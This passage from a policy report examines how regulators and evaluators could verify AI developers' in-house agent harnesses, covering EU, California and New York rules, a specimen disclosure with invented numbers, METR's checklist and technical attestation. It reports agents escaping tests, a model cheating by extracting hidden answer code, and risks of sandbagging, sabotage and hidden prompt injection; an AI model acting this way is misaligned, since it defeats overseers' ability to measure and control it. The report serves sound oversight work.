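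The two positions are compatible if the first covers models that eventually go on sale and the second covers the rest. But several members of the European Parliament say the Act does not cover the research and testing phase, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

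What this means for an in-house agent depends on which part of it is private:

- **The model is on sale in the EU and only the harness is private.** The Act covers the model, and the remaining question is whether the Commission's access extends to the harness.
- **The model is private now but will go on sale later.** On the Commission's view, the developer already has duties during training and internal use. In practice the Commission may learn about the model only when the developer announces it.
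- **The model never leaves the company.** The developer has its strongest argument that the Act does not apply, and the Commission may have to wait for an incident that affects Europe.

The third case is the most troubling because outsiders cannot test the model at all. An agent could greatly speed up a developer's research without leaving its test environment or touching a European computer. If the Commission keeps to the position its official described, nothing would prompt it to examine that agent.

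### The Commission's first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the AI Office, so his date is probably more reliable. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their stricter duties.

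Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information requested. For certain AI systems, however, Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request, though they can be fined for a false reply.

The EU sent AI developers two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of these powers but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions on independent testing are the most relevant to whether outside evaluators' harnesses are as strong as developers' in-house tools. The published descriptions do not mention such a comparison, though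 the requests themselves may include one.

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests, about 11 weeks after the date Mätzler gives for them. An in-house harness could change many times in 11 weeks. In the new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

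The incidents also show that a developer's own account can be incomplete. As Soares notes, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Virkkunen told ECO that she had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

A developer in that position might also struggle to identify its strongest harness, because thousands of agents may be running at once and individual teams may be changing their tools every week. An honest answer to the Commission could therefore be wrong, and checking it would require access to the systems.

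### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

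A summary could be accurate and still omit the harness. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53, like the Code, leaves open what developers should disclose about internal deployments. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Making research much faster does not by itself meet this definition, although it could make some of the listed harms more likely.

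The law's ban on false statements may be more useful. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Suppose a company correctly reports that its model solved 30 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks with the harness it used. If the company then claims that the model cannot carry out serious attacks, while its engineers know that it solves 70 percent of those tasks with an in-house harness, the claim could be misleading.

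SB 53 does not penalise statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never compared its harnesses might rely on this defence, since it would not know that its statement was wrong. The Attorney General could argue that ignoring an obviously better harness was unreasonable, but would first have to find out that it existed, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

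New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues treat it as similar enough to SB 53 and the EU Code that a single report on internal use could satisfy all three. They expect developers to submit confidentially to regulators the most sensitive material, such as signs of threats from insiders. A single detailed report would save developers work, but if it left out the harness, none of the regulators would learn about the harness from it.

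Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 auditor law both deal with audits, but how much an audit helps in judging a harness gap depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own safety policy could approve a test with a weak harness if the policy allowed it. The auditor might find the gap if allowed to open the test records and try the in-house tools.

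Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could learn a lot about a company's harnesses under the accord if the company cooperated, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a regulator could not use it to require that cooperation.

### Could a regulator obtain a paired test today?

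The European Commission could probably obtain a comparison of the evaluation harness with the developer's strongest in-house harness for a model on the EU market. It would first ask the developer for any existing comparison and enough information to identify the strongest in-house harness. If the answers were inadequate, it could open an evaluation, demand the same access as employees, and run the comparison itself. A developer might challenge the demand for the harness in court, but the regulation's references to tools, source code and employees' access give the Commission a strong case.

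The European Commission would find it harder to run its own tests on a model that has never left the company, because the developer could dispute whether the EU AI Act applies at all. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give state officials a comparable power. A prosecutor investigating a misleading statement might obtain records of a comparison, but only if the company had made one.

Getting access may also be slow. In May 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. European law can require a company to open its systems, but the company may still need the US government's permission. The New Indian Express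 later reported that the EU had waited months to test Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has about 125 employees, according to the same report, and they do much more than test the most powerful models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people and could interview developers' staff during investigations. These interviews could be valuable because an engineer can explain in an hour which tools the team actually uses. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the office far too small for the risks it oversees.

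A paired test needs fewer people than building a rival harness, because the developer has already built both harnesses. But the evaluators must tell whether the developer has given them its best harness, whether the settings are fair, and whether a failure comes from the model or the software. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel and on outside experts. A small team with the right experience could plausibly judge one comparison, but the office would struggle to repeat this for every major model and every important change to an in-house harness.

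## What would developers have to disclose?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for reports on how developers use models internally, but let the companies decide most of what goes in them. In April 2026, two groups of researchers proposed what such reports should contain. Others have drafted standards for describing a harness.

### Questions about internal deployments

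In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose into four categories. The table gives shortened versions of their example questions.

| Category | Example questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to the public ones? How do they score on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to them? Where do their abilities differ from those of public models? |
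| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place, and how has the company tested them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? What rules apply to staff? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How often does it review its practices? |

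Developers would publish a high-level summary and give a fuller report to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would update both after any significant change in how they use internal models, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They would report benchmark scores on a similar timetable, after each major update to an internal model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because much internal work is unrelated to a particular release. The same reasoning applies to harnesses, which engineers can improve without a new model.

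For companies that find the whole list too much, the paper lists four priorities: the behaviours they monitor, the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review.

The table of questions includes nothing about tools or the harness. Suppose a developer sells a model that its own engineers run in a much better private harness. The developer could truthfully answer that the internal model is identical to the public one and has the same abilities. It could also report a benchmark score from an ordinary harness. Its answer on autonomy might be a clue, since a model that works for days without steering probably has a good way of keeping track of its work, but nobody could calculate the difference between the two harnesses from that. Charnock and colleagues describe their list as non-exhaustive, so a question about the harness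 would fit their framework.

### Risk reports on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes closer to covering the harness. It advises developers to argue that internal use is safe by considering means, motive and opportunity: whether a model could do serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether its access and the company's safeguards would let it. The guide recommends assessing these factors separately for a model that misbehaves on its own and for an employee who misuses one.

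An inability claim is an argument about means. Delaney and colleagues expect such arguments to weaken soonest as models improve, and want them to allow for gains from further training and added tools. Several of their recommendations would tell a regulator something about harnesses:

- A technical annex would give the full method of every evaluation, including the prompts, the harness and the scoring criteria.
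- The report would state what share of software tasks the model can solve in the company's own codebase, because public benchmarks may not capture this. The guide concedes that the measure is hard to define, since someone must decide how much human review is too much for the work to count as autonomous.
- The report would also explain whether models can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether they can extend their own access.

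With these disclosures, a regulator would know which harness the testers used and have some idea of how well the in-house agent performs. But the testers' results and the in-house agent's results would come from different tasks, so the regulator could not tell how much the in-house harness adds.

Under the guide, adding one tool or editing a system prompt does not by itself require a new report, but an accumulation of such changes can. If a change seriously undermines the previous safety argument, the developer should send a comprehensive update within 14 days. A quarterly report is due in any case. Each new tool looks minor on its own, so someone has to notice when the combined change has become significant. Repeating a paired test would help, because the developer could agree in advance to report whenever the gap had grown by, say, five points.

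### Standards that name the harness

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI research. Developers would state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. They would also report results under alternative conditions, which could include a second harness. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if the harness is private, even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat the test.

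*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" that covers only the harness, under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The paper's completed example is a table of seven short rows. It describes a harness that allows 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, limits the context to 32,000 tokens, summarises older steps, tries a failed tool three times and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

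Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of harnesses relative to models, because the researchers chose models of similar ability and deliberately made the simplest harness basic. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. Either result is a good reason for developers to describe both the harness and the model.

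Gertler and colleagues add that a description written at release can go out of date during a single run, because some agents edit their own instructions, tools and permissions. They want developers to record what they ship, which parts can change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. When engineers keep adjusting an in-house agent, the run's record may be the only reliable evidence of which harness produced a score.

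Academic researchers often fall short of these standards. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored AgentBench highest among agent benchmarks, but the AgentBench paper describes its harness only partly and doesn't report cost in tokens or dollars.

### A specimen harness disclosure

The sample disclosure below was written for this report. It combines items from these proposals with a paired test against the developer's strongest in-house agent. The developer and all the numbers are invented. Suppose the developer claims its model cannot automate AI research, and would withdraw the claim if the model solved half of a set of 200 research tasks.

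| Line | Harness in the published test | Strongest in-house harness |
|---|---|---|
| Version date | 2 March | 27 April |
| Tools | Command line, file editor | The same, plus internal code search and a tool for scheduling experiments |
| Context handling | Deletes the oldest messages when the context is full | Summarises old messages and keeps the model's private reasoning |
| Parallel agents | 1 | Up to 12 |
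| Usual budget per task | 10 million tokens, 8 hours | 60 million tokens, 48 hours |
| Human help | None | Staff step in on 35% of tasks in daily use, but not in the tests below |
| Paired test, both at 10 million tokens and 8 hours | 60 tasks solved (30%) | 84 tasks solved (42%) |
| Tasks that only this harness solved | 8 | 32 |
| Same tasks at the usual in-house budget | Not run | 94 tasks solved (47%) |

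The version dates show that the in-house harness is eight weeks newer than the one in the published test. A reader in August can also tell that the comparison describes the harness of late April, which engineers have probably changed since. Similarly, *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids testing in commercial harnesses because nobody can reproduce a score once the company has updated the harness.

The tools line helps a reader judge which claims are in doubt, since a tool for scheduling experiments matters for AI research but hardly at all for biology. It also shows where the paired test may understate the in-house harness's advantage at work. Internal code search, for example, is useful in the company's codebase but has nothing to search in a benchmark task that comes with its own files. The IAPS measure of success in the company's own codebase would therefore be a useful addition.

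The published test has a known weakness in how it handles context. OpenAI found that deleting old messages and discarding private reasoning greatly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. An outside evaluator who read this disclosure could correct both settings and repeat the test without seeing the in-house harness.

The number of parallel agents affects what counts as an equal budget. Twelve agents working for eight hours do a combined 96 hours of work, so a time limit alone would give the in-house harness a large advantage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends giving a group of agents the same total budget as a strong single agent. In the specimen, the 10 million tokens must therefore cover all 12 agents.

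The developer should state the budget in tokens because the name of a setting may not reveal it. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its reasoning settings allow. Retries should count towards the total, since *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) warns that hidden retries can account for an apparent improvement. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) says that developers can claim equal budgets only if they fixed a common limit before the test.

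The line on human help shows that the 42 percent does not measure what agents and staff achieve together, because staff step in on about a third of tasks in daily use.

The paired test gives a harness gap of 12 points. The numbers of tasks that only one harness solved allow a reader to estimate its margin of error. If *b* is the number that only the in-house harness solved, *c* the number that only the test harness solved and *n* the total, the approximate 95 percent margin is

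1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 32, *c* = 8 and *n* = 200, the margin is about 6 points, so the gap is probably between 6 and 18 points. A reader who had only the two scores and treated them as independent would get a margin of about 9 points, so disclosing *b* and *c* as well makes the estimate noticeably more precise.

At equal budgets, the inability claim still holds. The in-house score of 42 percent has a margin of about 7 points, so its upper end is 49 percent, just under the 50 percent threshold. But at the budget staff normally use, the score is 47 percent and the upper end is about 54. The disclosure therefore shows readers that the model is 3 points below the threshold in the conditions that matter, rather than the 20 points suggested by the published result, and that the developer cannot confidently rule out that the model has crossed it.

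### Objections to disclosure

Developers may regard the design of a harness as a trade secret. They have some reason to, since CodeEvolve matched AlphaEvolve on some problems after Google had described how AlphaEvolve worked. But most of the specimen describes what the harness has and how well it performs, without explaining how to build it. Gertler and colleagues argue that public disclosure need not include source code or private prompts. They cite the software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, as a partial disclosure that made software supply chains easier to audit. OpenAI's safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, already allows it to redact or summarise published test results to protect intellectual property, so a developer can commit to disclosure and still keep some secrets. Such exceptions need limits, because a company could also use them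 to hide an embarrassing gap.

Disclosure might also help rivals move faster. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company might speed up its own research if it learned that a competitor had shifted much more computing power to internal use. They suggest publishing normalised or high-level figures and giving the rest to regulators, or to others under non-disclosure agreements. Publishing the harness gap probably adds little to this risk, since public comparisons have already shown that a better harness can make a large difference. A rival would learn more about how to catch up from exact budgets and numbers of agents, which the public has less need to know.

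Some details could also help attackers. Gertler and colleagues attribute much of an agent's vulnerability to its harness. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description or in a web page that the agent reads, or alter a tool after the company has approved it. A list of the exact tools and the rules for using them would make such attacks easier to plan. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might also read a published report. The specimen therefore leaves out permissions and monitors, since readers can estimate the gap without them. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the system card.

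Reporting also takes work. Charnock and colleagues did not study how much, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. The computing cost of a paired test is easier to estimate. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on 1,800 attempts that used 261 million tokens, or roughly $0.83 per million. At that price, the three runs in the specimen, which could use at most 16 billion tokens, would cost about $13,000. OpenAI reported that its heaviest internal users use more than $7,000 of model time a day, so $13,000 would cover less than two days of that use. A frontier model might cost several times as much per token, but the bill would still be small for a large developer.

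Staff time may be the larger expense, because engineers have to make the test tasks work in a harness built for something else. A company could save some of that time by generating the description automatically from the harness's configuration, as Gertler and colleagues recommend. It could also repeat the paired test quarterly or after a major change, rather than every time an engineer adds a tool.

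When benchmark scores are near 100 percent, a small gap in percentage points can hide a large improvement. A rise from 96 to 99 percent is a gain of about 1.42 in log-odds, compared with only 0.52 for the specimen's rise from 30 to 42 percent. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the most capable models may be approaching the top of both.

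When a test is saturated, a developer can use harder tasks, including real work from its own codebase, or compare how much each harness spends to solve the same task. Saturation matters less for claims that a model can't do something than for measuring progress, because a developer can't base such a claim on a test where the model solves nearly every task.

Pressure to disclose might even discourage companies from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal governance, and it applies strongly to harnesses, because a developer that never runs a paired test has no gap to report. The IAPS guide usefully recommends that a company that omits a type of evidence explain why it would be uninformative. If the specimen were a standard form, a developer could write "not run" beside the paired test but would have to give a reason. A reader could then treat the published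 score as a lower bound on what the model can do inside the company.

### Public and private lines

The objections apply to some lines much more than others. The next table, also a synthesis, divides the specimen accordingly.

| Line | Could be public | Only for regulators or trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Version date | Dates of both harnesses and of the test | Log of changes since the last report |
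| Tools | General types | Full list, descriptions and connections to internal systems |
| Context handling | Whether the harness deletes or summarises, and whether it keeps reasoning | Exact rules and prompts |
| Parallel agents | One or several | Number, and how they divide the work |
| Budget | Exact budget of each test | Usual in-house budget |
| Human help | Whether staff helped during the test, and a rough share for daily use | Records of what staff did |
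| Paired test | Both scores, the overlap and the margin of error | Results for each task and transcripts |

The paired-test scores are the most useful item to publish, and they reveal little about the harness's design. It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the test at the usual in-house budget, because publishing its exact conditions would reveal how much the company spends on each task. The developer could publish the 47 percent result and describe the budget only as "several times larger", while giving a regulator the exact budget.

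A company that refused to publish any scores could still say whether the in-house result was below the danger threshold. In the specimen, that statement would be true but would hide how close the result was to the threshold. Someone given the full figures privately could ask for a larger set of tasks or a second run before accepting the claim. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to check a report without access to the internal models and the systems around them, and this applies to every line here.

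## What can an attestation establish?

Outsiders who cannot inspect a developer's harnesses can still ask its staff about them. METR did this in the summer of 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions and used the answers to judge whether its own test results might be misleading.

### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to deceive them strategically about its abilities, to sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. These conclusions depended on how well METR's tests had drawn out the model's abilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists three assumptions that METR considered important, with examples of what OpenAI told METR about each.

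| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
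| METR's results were consistent with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

OpenAI's answer about internal tools is the relevant one for harnesses. It covers only what OpenAI knew, and the published summary doesn't quantify "drastically", so a private harness that added 12 points might not have counted. METR could accept this imprecision because it thought GPT-5 was far from dangerous and that its conclusions would probably hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. Readers would need a number for a model only a few points below a danger threshold.

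METR inferred from the answers that GPT-5 had probably not made the sudden leap in ability it would have needed to fake its results undetected. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the checklist increased its confidence in the measured capabilities and the monitoring results. According to OpenAI's system card, METR was much more confident in these conclusions than in those of its earlier pre-release evaluations.

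METR's public report on GPT-5 omitted details of the checklist and its specific language, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed these omissions in a comment on the forum LessWrong and said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. But readers can't tell from the summary whether METR and OpenAI had agreed on what would count as a drastic improvement.

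METR repeated the method in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, adding questions to the checklist about whether the model had easy opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI. METR sent the checklist on 5 November, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November and gave OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. It did not independently verify the answers, and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

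In August, OpenAI said it knew of no internal tools that drastically improved performance, but in November it said instead that it had shared any such tools with METR. The November answer leaves open whether such tools existed, but it is more useful if the evaluator has time to act on it, because an evaluator who has a tool can measure its effect. If METR had learned of a tool only from the November answers, it would have had four days to try it before sending the draft.

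METR tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's public harness, and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person less than an hour. The estimate in METR's own harness was about 2 hours 40 minutes. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and OpenAI's researchers may connect Codex to private tools that METR did not have.

By 2026, METR regularly asked developers for information. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report, along with a guide to setting up the Codex harness. The Frontier Risk Report also drew on statements from Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, these included statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

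### A more exact statement

A developer could attest to something more precise than the absence of drastic improvements:

*As of this date, no agent in regular internal use scores more than X points above the reported harness on this task set.*

The reported harness is the one used in the published test. To support an inability claim, X must be smaller than the distance from the published score to the danger threshold. That distance is 20 points in the specimen disclosure, so a developer might choose X = 15 and leave 5 points for error.

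Even this wording needs to specify the budget. The specimen's in-house agent was 12 points ahead at equal budgets and 17 points ahead at the budget staff normally use, so with X = 15 the statement would be true in one case and false in the other.

It also needs a rule about cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in METR's test environment, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The last figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR thinks that the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats, so two harnesses could differ in score because one leads the model to cheat more.

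"No agent" includes agents that run on a newer, unreleased model, which is the right scope for a claim about the company's overall risk. A claim about a particular model should add "running this model", or it might be false for reasons unrelated to the harness. When METR projected OpenAI's progress beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed for the possibility that the company had been using a similarly capable model for 60 days before release.

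With those details settled, different forms of attestation would support the statement to different degrees.

| Form | What it would establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer by staff | The people who answered say they know of no agent above the limit | They may not have looked |
| Statement signed by a named officer | The same, with someone legally responsible if it is false | The officer depends on what engineers report |
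| Auditor's opinion | An outsider examined evidence and found no agent above the limit | The auditor may not have seen every agent |
| Paired test run or witnessed by an outsider | The measured gap between two harnesses | The developer may not have supplied its strongest harness |
| Technical attestation | A particular harness produced a particular score | A different harness may score higher |

### The word of staff and officers

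An assessor can weigh a "yes" from staff with the same formula used for a failed test. If staff always confirm a true statement and confirm a false one with probability *q*, a "yes" raises a prior probability of 50% that the statement is true to 1/(1 + *q*).

Staff might confirm a false statement because they don't know it is false or because they are dishonest. Let *u* be the probability that nobody who answers knows of the stronger agent's score, and let *d* be the probability that people who do know confirm the statement anyway. If people who don't know simply say yes, then

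*q* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*d*.

If *u* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, a statement that gets a "yes" is about 63 percent likely to be true. Making staff ten times less likely to lie, with *d* = 0.02, raises this only to 66 percent. If *d* stays at 0.2 but staff run the comparison first, reducing *u* to 0.1, the likelihood rises from 63 to 78 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why penalties for lying achieve little if nobody has checked.

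A signed statement from a named officer mainly reduces *d*, because the officer could face legal consequences for a false one. It might also reduce *u*, since a cautious officer would want to see a paired test before signing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) cites accounting research in which requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results, which is some evidence that personal responsibility matters. But that research concerned auditors, and a company officer has stronger reasons to favour the company.

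An officer's lawyers would probably want to add "to the best of my knowledge". Those words are fair to someone who can't personally inspect thousands of agents, but they also let an officer who knows nothing about the matter sign truthfully. A regulator could accept them if the officer also lists the harnesses staff compared, the teams they asked and the date of each test. The officer would then be attesting to a search as well as a belief, and an investigator could later check whether the search took place.

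### An auditor's opinion

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and depend less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss the test statement, so the third column below is an inference from their account of what auditors could detect at each level.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What an auditor could say about the test statement | What the auditor could still miss |
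|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Documents and interviews gave no sign of a stronger agent | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's comparison for a sample of agents | Agents outside the sample, sustained concealment |
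| 3: high | Several years; could cost several million dollars a year | The auditor could examine any agent and monitored changes | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; could cost several million dollars a year | The statement holds even if the company tried to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

Brundage and colleagues regard METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first audits at Level 1. In January 2026, they thought that, with investment, Level 2 might become practical by the middle of the year, Level 3 in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, though they were very uncertain about Levels 3 and 4. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An audit that could support the test statement against a determined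 liar is therefore some way off.

They also warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. One cause is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines a well-behaved public product and misses internal research models or tools with broader permissions. An auditor who compared the reported harness with Claude Code or Codex could make this mistake by assuming that the commercial product is the company's strongest agent.

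Random sampling is a poor way to find the strongest agent. Suppose a company has 40 versions of its harness and only one exceeds the limit. An auditor who tests five at random has an 87.5 percent chance of missing it. An auditor would do better to ask engineers which version they choose for their hardest problems, then check the answers against records of computing use. Auditors at Level 2 would have both interviews and such records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

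Payment can also influence an opinion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access after an unfavourable finding. An auditor of the test statement would feel this pressure especially strongly, because the company decides whether to reveal its in-house agents at all.

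### A paired test with an outsider present

A paired test measures the gap, which an opinion based on documents cannot do, but the result still has a margin of error. The specimen's gap could plausibly be as large as 18 points, so with X = 15 the test would not confirm the statement. With four times as many tasks and the same pattern of results, the margin would shrink from 6 points to 3, and the upper end of the range would be 15. The parties should agree before the test whether X applies to the measured gap or to the upper end.

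An outsider who runs the test can choose the budget, repeat surprising results and read the records of failures. A witness who watches staff run it sees the settings they chose, but may not notice if they have turned off a useful feature. Neither can be sure from the test alone that the company supplied its strongest harness. They could compare the supplied harness with the one the company's engineers used the previous week, but they would need access to records of daily work.

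In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks people who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline in its public harness, Codex, which it calls a "common floor". It also advises them on how to get the best performance. Both measures make published scores less likely to be far too low. But the test statement is about the highest score inside the company, and a minimum standard for outside tests does not limit how far in-house agents can exceed that standard.

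The outsider also needs the right to report a bad result. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a witness to a paired test had the same contract, the developer might let it report a small gap but block it from reporting a large one.

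### How technical attestation works

Technical attestation replaces some trust in people with trust in hardware and cryptography. It would let a developer prove that a particular harness produced a particular result without showing outsiders the harness's code. A test would involve these steps:

1. **Fingerprint the harness.** A program computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the input. The developer publishes or deposits the fingerprint before the test. It should cover everything that affects the score: the code, prompts, tools and settings, the model's weights, the tasks and the scoring program.
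2. **Run it in protected hardware.** A secure enclave is a part of a chip that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the people who operate it. The chip fingerprints the software as it loads, so that nobody can substitute another version unnoticed.
3. **Sign the log.** The software records each model call, tool result and score. To make deletions detectable, it combines each entry *e* with the fingerprint of everything before it: *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where H is the hash function. At the end, the chip signs the last fingerprint, the software's fingerprint and the score with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
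4. **Verify the signature.** An outsider uses the chip maker's public key to check that a genuine chip signed the record, and compares the fingerprints with those the developer deposited. The record should also contain a random number that the outsider chose just before the run, which prevents the developer from passing off an old result as new.

For the test statement, the developer would do this once with the reported harness and once with the in-house harness. The outsider could then verify both scores and the difference between them without learning how the in-house harness works.

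OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards they tested, along with the limits on turns, tokens, retries and time. The fingerprint would have to include all of these. If it left out the token limit, the developer could run its actual in-house harness with a very low limit and get a valid signature for a misleadingly low score.

Repeated runs create a similar problem, because a developer that wants a low in-house score could report only the lowest result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten will on average be about 4.6 points below the typical score. The outsider can prevent this by issuing one random number for each permitted run and requiring a signed result for every number.

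An in-house agent is harder to fingerprint than a self-contained program. It may call an internal code search or schedule experiments on other machines. The enclave can record the replies but cannot verify the systems that sent them. If the agent rewrites its own instructions during a run, the log would also have to record every later version.

The technology is also immature for tests of this size. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's PySyft software has run protected evaluations with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small systems outside production. Charnock and colleagues write that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, but Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have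 to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

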